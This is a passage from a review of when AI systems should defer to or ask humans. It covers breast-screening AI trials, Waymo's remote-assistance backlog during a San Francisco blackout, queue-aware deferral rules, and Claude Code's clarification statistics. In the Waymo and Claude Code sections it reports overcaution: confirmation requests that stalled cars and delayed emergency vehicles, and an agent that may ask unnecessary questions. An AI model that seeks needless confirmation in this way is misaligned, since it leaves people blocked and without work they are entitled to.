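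Their results on real chest X-rays are more modest. When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, combining it with the image was no better than deferring. When the expert also gave probabilities for four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%, with the system asking about 90% of the images. But the comparison favors the new method, because each probability was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported that condition, while the deferral system received a single simulated verdict, so some of the gain may come from consulting several physicians.

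### Decision referral in simulation

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they find, and their specificity is the share of healthy women they clear.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a form of deferral called decision referral on past examinations. The AI system gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It classifies the examination as normal if the score is below a lower threshold and as suspicious if the score is above an upper threshold. A radiologist decides the rest. The rule doesn't estimate the radiologist's accuracy on each case, but Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds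 by checking the combined results of the AI system and radiologists on separate data.

On examinations from two screening sites that hadn't contributed to training, the results were:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but combining the two was better than using either alone because the AI was more accurate on the cases where it was confident. It correctly classified 63% of all examinations as normal. Among 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, a radiologist using this deferral rule would find about 16 more cancers and raise about 1,000 fewer false alarms.

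Other thresholds gave different tradeoffs. One pair raised sensitivity by 6.1 points and lowered specificity by 2.4, while another raised specificity by 2.5 points and left sensitivity about the same.

These numbers rest on an answer key that included only cancers detected by screening, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation could show the AI finding cancers that one radiologist had missed, but not cancers that both had missed. It also treated the AI's confident classifications as final. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

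The choice of answer key greatly affects sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system, followed British women for 39 months and also examined cancers that screening had missed. The first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7%, and the AI's was 54.1%.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes another approach, CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an AI system and when to defer to clinicians. CoDoC learns from records of the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, so it takes the clinicians' accuracy into account. But it doesn't use the image itself, so it makes the same choice for two images with the same score, even if clinicians are much better at reading one of them.

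In a simulation on British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. This comparison is more demanding than Leibig and colleagues' because it is against the full process with two readers. In tests on tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for only three of five commercial AI systems.

### PRAIM: observational evidence from Germany

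PRAIM tested a later version of the Vara system in ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

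The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI software. The control group had ordinary double reading. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters because the groups were not randomized. Radiologists chose the software for each examination, and some used the AI viewer mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. Without adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers and changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the control group's to slightly lower.

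Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences in the readers and in the AI's classifications, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. They also ran a placebo test, which should show no effect. It showed a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

The alerts provide more direct evidence, which doesn't depend on the statistical adjustment. They led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some of them.

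### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, so its comparison doesn't depend on which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI. The trial used a different product, Transpara, and a different rule. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with AI scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

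The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 from a later analysis, along with a 44% reduction in reading workload.

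The full results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, also counted interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one:

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
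| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers was not. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The 95% interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met this aim.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found about 1.4 more per 1,000 women with AI, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the additional cancers may be ones the next screening would have found, or ones that would never have caused harm. The second possibility is a particular concern for in-situ cancers, which haven't invaded the surrounding tissue. In MASAI, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is reassuring.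 But in PRAIM, in-situ cancers made up 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000.

### Whether the simulations were right

The studies differ too much for a simple comparison of their headline numbers:

| Study | Evidence | What the AI's output decides | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | simulation | the result, when the AI is confident | one radiologist |
| CoDoC | simulation | whether the AI or the clinicians decide | double reading |
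| PRAIM | observational | which examinations get a tag or an alert | double reading |
| MASAI | randomised trial | whether one or two radiologists read | double reading |

Some of Leibig and colleagues' estimates can be checked against PRAIM. Their system correctly classified 63% of examinations as normal at the new sites, and the later version tagged 57% as normal in PRAIM, against a target of about 60%. The simulation also predicted fewer false alarms from each reader, which should have led to fewer consensus conferences, but the number per 1,000 women hardly changed in PRAIM.

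PRAIM doesn't refute the simulation, because it didn't follow the simulated rule. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Consensus conferences would have fallen by 19%, recalls by 15% and reading workload by 57%. Screening in the AI group would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite a normal tag, but the group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. That calculation is itself a simulation, and it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

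The simulation could not show an improvement in cancer detection over double reading, because its data excluded any cancer that double reading had missed. It therefore gave no estimate of detection that PRAIM could confirm. Both clinical studies found an improvement, but at least one radiologist read every examination in each study. They support using AI alongside radiologists, but neither tested letting the AI clear women alone.

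Thresholds set on old data may also need adjustment. When researchers ran Google's system on live examinations at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds. Software updates can also shift scores. Vara's AI models changed three times during PRAIM. In the comparison of model versions, an older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer one to 93.5%. Under a rule like MASAI's, that update would send more of these cancers to two readers.

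### How radiologists respond

Simulations of deferral reuse decisions that experts made when they were reading everything, so they assume that an expert would judge a deferred case the same way. In the example with 300 images, deferring the images taken after surgery is worthwhile only if the expert's accuracy on them stays above 85%. Referring an examination could make a radiologist more careful or more inclined to suspect cancer, while tagging it as normal could make the radiologist less careful. Leibig and colleagues planned to hide the AI's classification of referred examinations for this reason, although a radiologist who knows the rule can still infer that the AI didn't clear them.

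In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 AI alerts they saw (48%), whereas the simulation assumed they would accept all of them. Follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts were for real cancers.

Radiologists also spent less time on examinations tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations without a tag or alert. The tag may have made them hurry, but normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

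A better test is to compare examinations that the AI considered normal in both groups. Radiologists sent almost the same share to a consensus conference, 5.2% in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group. But they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). One would expect this difference if the tag made radiologists less attentive. However, there were few enough cancers for chance to explain it, and the rates aren't adjusted for differences between readers. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag in their list of examinations before switching software.

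MASAI can't settle the question because it varied the AI's support and the number of readers together, so any effect of the scores on the readers' judgement can't be separated out. To isolate that effect, a trial would have to show the AI's classification for a random half of the examinations and hide it for the rest, with the same number of radiologists reading each examination.

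## Robotaxis and coding agents in daily use

In the screening trials, radiologists read every examination that the rules assigned to them. Most oracle baselines similarly assume that the helper is always available and that every request carries the same penalty. Researchers can test those assumptions with records from driverless taxis and coding agents in daily use.

### The San Francisco power cut

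A Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed can send a question to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agent gives advice, which the car can use or reject, but doesn't drive the car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works only if few cars need help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account of the outage, reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

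Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. For the first few hours, its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers took longer. A car that has requested confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

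Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some reports mistook these stops for 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo doesn't report how many stops slow answers caused, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's phone line for first responders was also overloaded, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes an emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold.

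Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. The original rule suited a small fleet but became too cautious for a large one, although each dark intersection was no safer than before.

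The harm from a slow answer also depends on what the car does while it waits. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a low-risk state from one that simply pauses. A car at the side of the road can wait ten minutes with little effect on anyone but its passengers, while a car stopped in an intersection blocks other traffic.

A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and asked whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, found that the remote agent replied "No" and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. Asking was reasonable, and an evaluation that assumes a perfect helper would have counted the case as a success.

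### When requests share a queue

A request that is right in isolation can become wrong when many arrive together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each minute of waiting counts as a loss of 1 and an agent needs half a minute per request. A car that crosses a dark intersection without confirmation has a 2% chance of a mistake that counts as a loss of 200, so the average loss from going ahead is 4. A lone car should ask, because the loss from waiting is only 0.5.

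Now 20 cars ask the same agent at once. The first waits half a minute, the second one minute, and so on up to ten minutes for the last, for a total loss of 105. If none asked, the total would be 80. The lowest possible total is 66, reached when 8 cars ask and 12 go ahead.

Even the first car in the queue does harm by asking. Its own wait is short, but it adds half a minute to each of the 19 waits behind it, so its request causes a total loss of 10. If the others are going to ask anyway, the first car should go ahead alone, which reduces the total loss by 6. An evaluator who counted the usual loss of 0.5 per request would get a total of only 10 for all 20 requests. Always asking would then look far better than never asking, even though it is worse. If a mistake caused a loss of 2,000, however, all 20 cars should ask and wait.

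*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) turns this idea into a rule. In its model, an AI system immediately decides whether to keep or remove each new post on a social platform, and can also queue the post for human review. A wrong decision keeps doing harm until a person reviews the post.

For posts of type $k$, let $r_k$ be the expected harm per period under the better of the two automatic decisions, and $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which people view the post. Without a review, the expected loss is $r_k\ell_k$. If $Q_k(t)$ posts of the same type are already waiting at time $t$, the system should send a new one to review only if

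$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\ \ge\ Q_k(t),$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets how much congestion to accept. The ordinary cost rule compares the expected loss with a fixed price, while this one compares it with a price that rises with the queue.

In their example, one post arrives in every period, and a single reviewer has an even chance of finishing a review in each period. The table applies the model to posts with $r=1$ and $\ell=100$, using the value of $\beta$ that Lykouris and Weng recommend:

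| Policy | Average loss per post |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 100 |
| Always ask | close to 100 in a long run |
| Ask only while at most 10 posts are waiting | 61 |
| Best use of the reviewer, ignoring delays | 50 |
| Hindsight oracle without a limit on reviews | 0 |

Always asking fails because the queue grows by half a post per period, until every review comes too late to matter. The third policy also leaves half the posts without a review, but the rest wait only about 22 periods. Its regret is 61 against the hindsight oracle and 11 against the reference with one reviewer. The difference of 50 comes from the shortage of reviewers, which no rule for when to ask can fix.

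A reference with limited capacity can still be too demanding if it averages that capacity over a long period. Lykouris and Weng describe a case where all the posts expire before any reviewer starts work. The averaged reference has zero loss, although no policy could get a post reviewed in time. They therefore count only the reviews that people can do within a limited window. Similarly, remote agents who were idle at noon in San Francisco could not help the cars that requested help at 5 p.m.

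Waymo's two changes work differently from this rule. The alert leaves Waymo's staff to decide how to respond, and the blackout marking reduces the cars' uncertainty and therefore their need to ask for help. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, but a reviewer was wrong in the school bus incident.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

A coding agent usually doesn't share its user with other agents, so congestion matters less, but the user may be busy or away. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the sessions by complexity because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

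Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty. This is weak evidence because complex tasks probably take more steps, and an agent that asked at random steps would also ask more often on longer tasks. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

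Claude also sorted the reasons for the stops, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
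| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Benchmarks such as HiL-Bench mostly test the kind of question in the third row, which asks for a missing fact with one correct answer. But the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice, which often has no single correct answer for a benchmark to store.

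Interruption rates depend on the user as well as the agent. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users seem to have watched the work and stepped in when necessary, instead of checking every action. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that the agent asked too little.

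### Why the logs contain no oracle

A log records what happened after the agent asked or carried on, but not what would have happened if it had done the opposite. Suppose Claude asks a question in each of 100 sessions and 90 end well. The log would look the same whether Claude would have guessed correctly in 85 of those sessions or only 30, but the questions would have added 5 successes in the first case and 60 in the second.

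The same problem affects the decision not to ask. When a user interrupts to supply a missing fact, Claude may have overlooked a question it should have asked, or the user may have thought of the fact only after seeing the work. Even if nobody interrupts, a mistake may have gone unnoticed. Waymo similarly argued to its regulator that without an expert review of each of the stops in San Francisco, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it got.

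Developers could estimate the missing outcomes by making the agent act on its best guess instead of asking in a random share of low-risk sessions. They could also replay a recorded session from the moment of the question, as Jiang and colleagues did with their exploring robot.

None of these studies links a help-seeking score to incidents after release. To look for a link, researchers would need scores, request records and incident reports for the same systems. Companies don't always share such records. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

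### Simulated and real users

Many benchmarks have a language model play the user because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

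The simulated users were more cooperative than real people and gave more information at once. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of the messages from people. Simulated users like these can hide poor help-seeking, because an agent that rarely asks loses little if the user has already given it the facts. It was also hard to make the simulators more realistic by instructing them. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real users behave, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale where people scored 92.7.

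Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with people. They chose 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark, spread evenly over six levels of success with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with people in the United States was similar, at 45.2%, but the results differed more within individual levels. With these people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with no simulated successes and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

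The first of these differences may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. The agent had failed each of the hardest tasks five times in a row with the simulated user, but a task with a true success rate of 31% would also fail five times in a row 16% of the time. Other results don't depend on this selection. On all 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%. With human users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

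The choice of simulated user therefore affects the oracle gap. An agent that gets every fact at the start doesn't need to question anyone, so the full-information ceiling is the same whichever simulated user is chosen. If that ceiling were 90%, the success rates in Zhou and colleagues' study would leave a gap of 12 points with the most helpful simulated user and 26 points with people.

HiL-Bench could make agents look worse than they are, because its simulated person rejects broad questions that a colleague might understand, but it could also make them look better, because that person always has the exact answer ready. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, so only a test with programmers could show which effect is larger.

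They recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. However, their participants were playing a role and had the task instructions in front of them. A test of help-seeking should also include people who don't know the answer or who reply after the agent has moved on.
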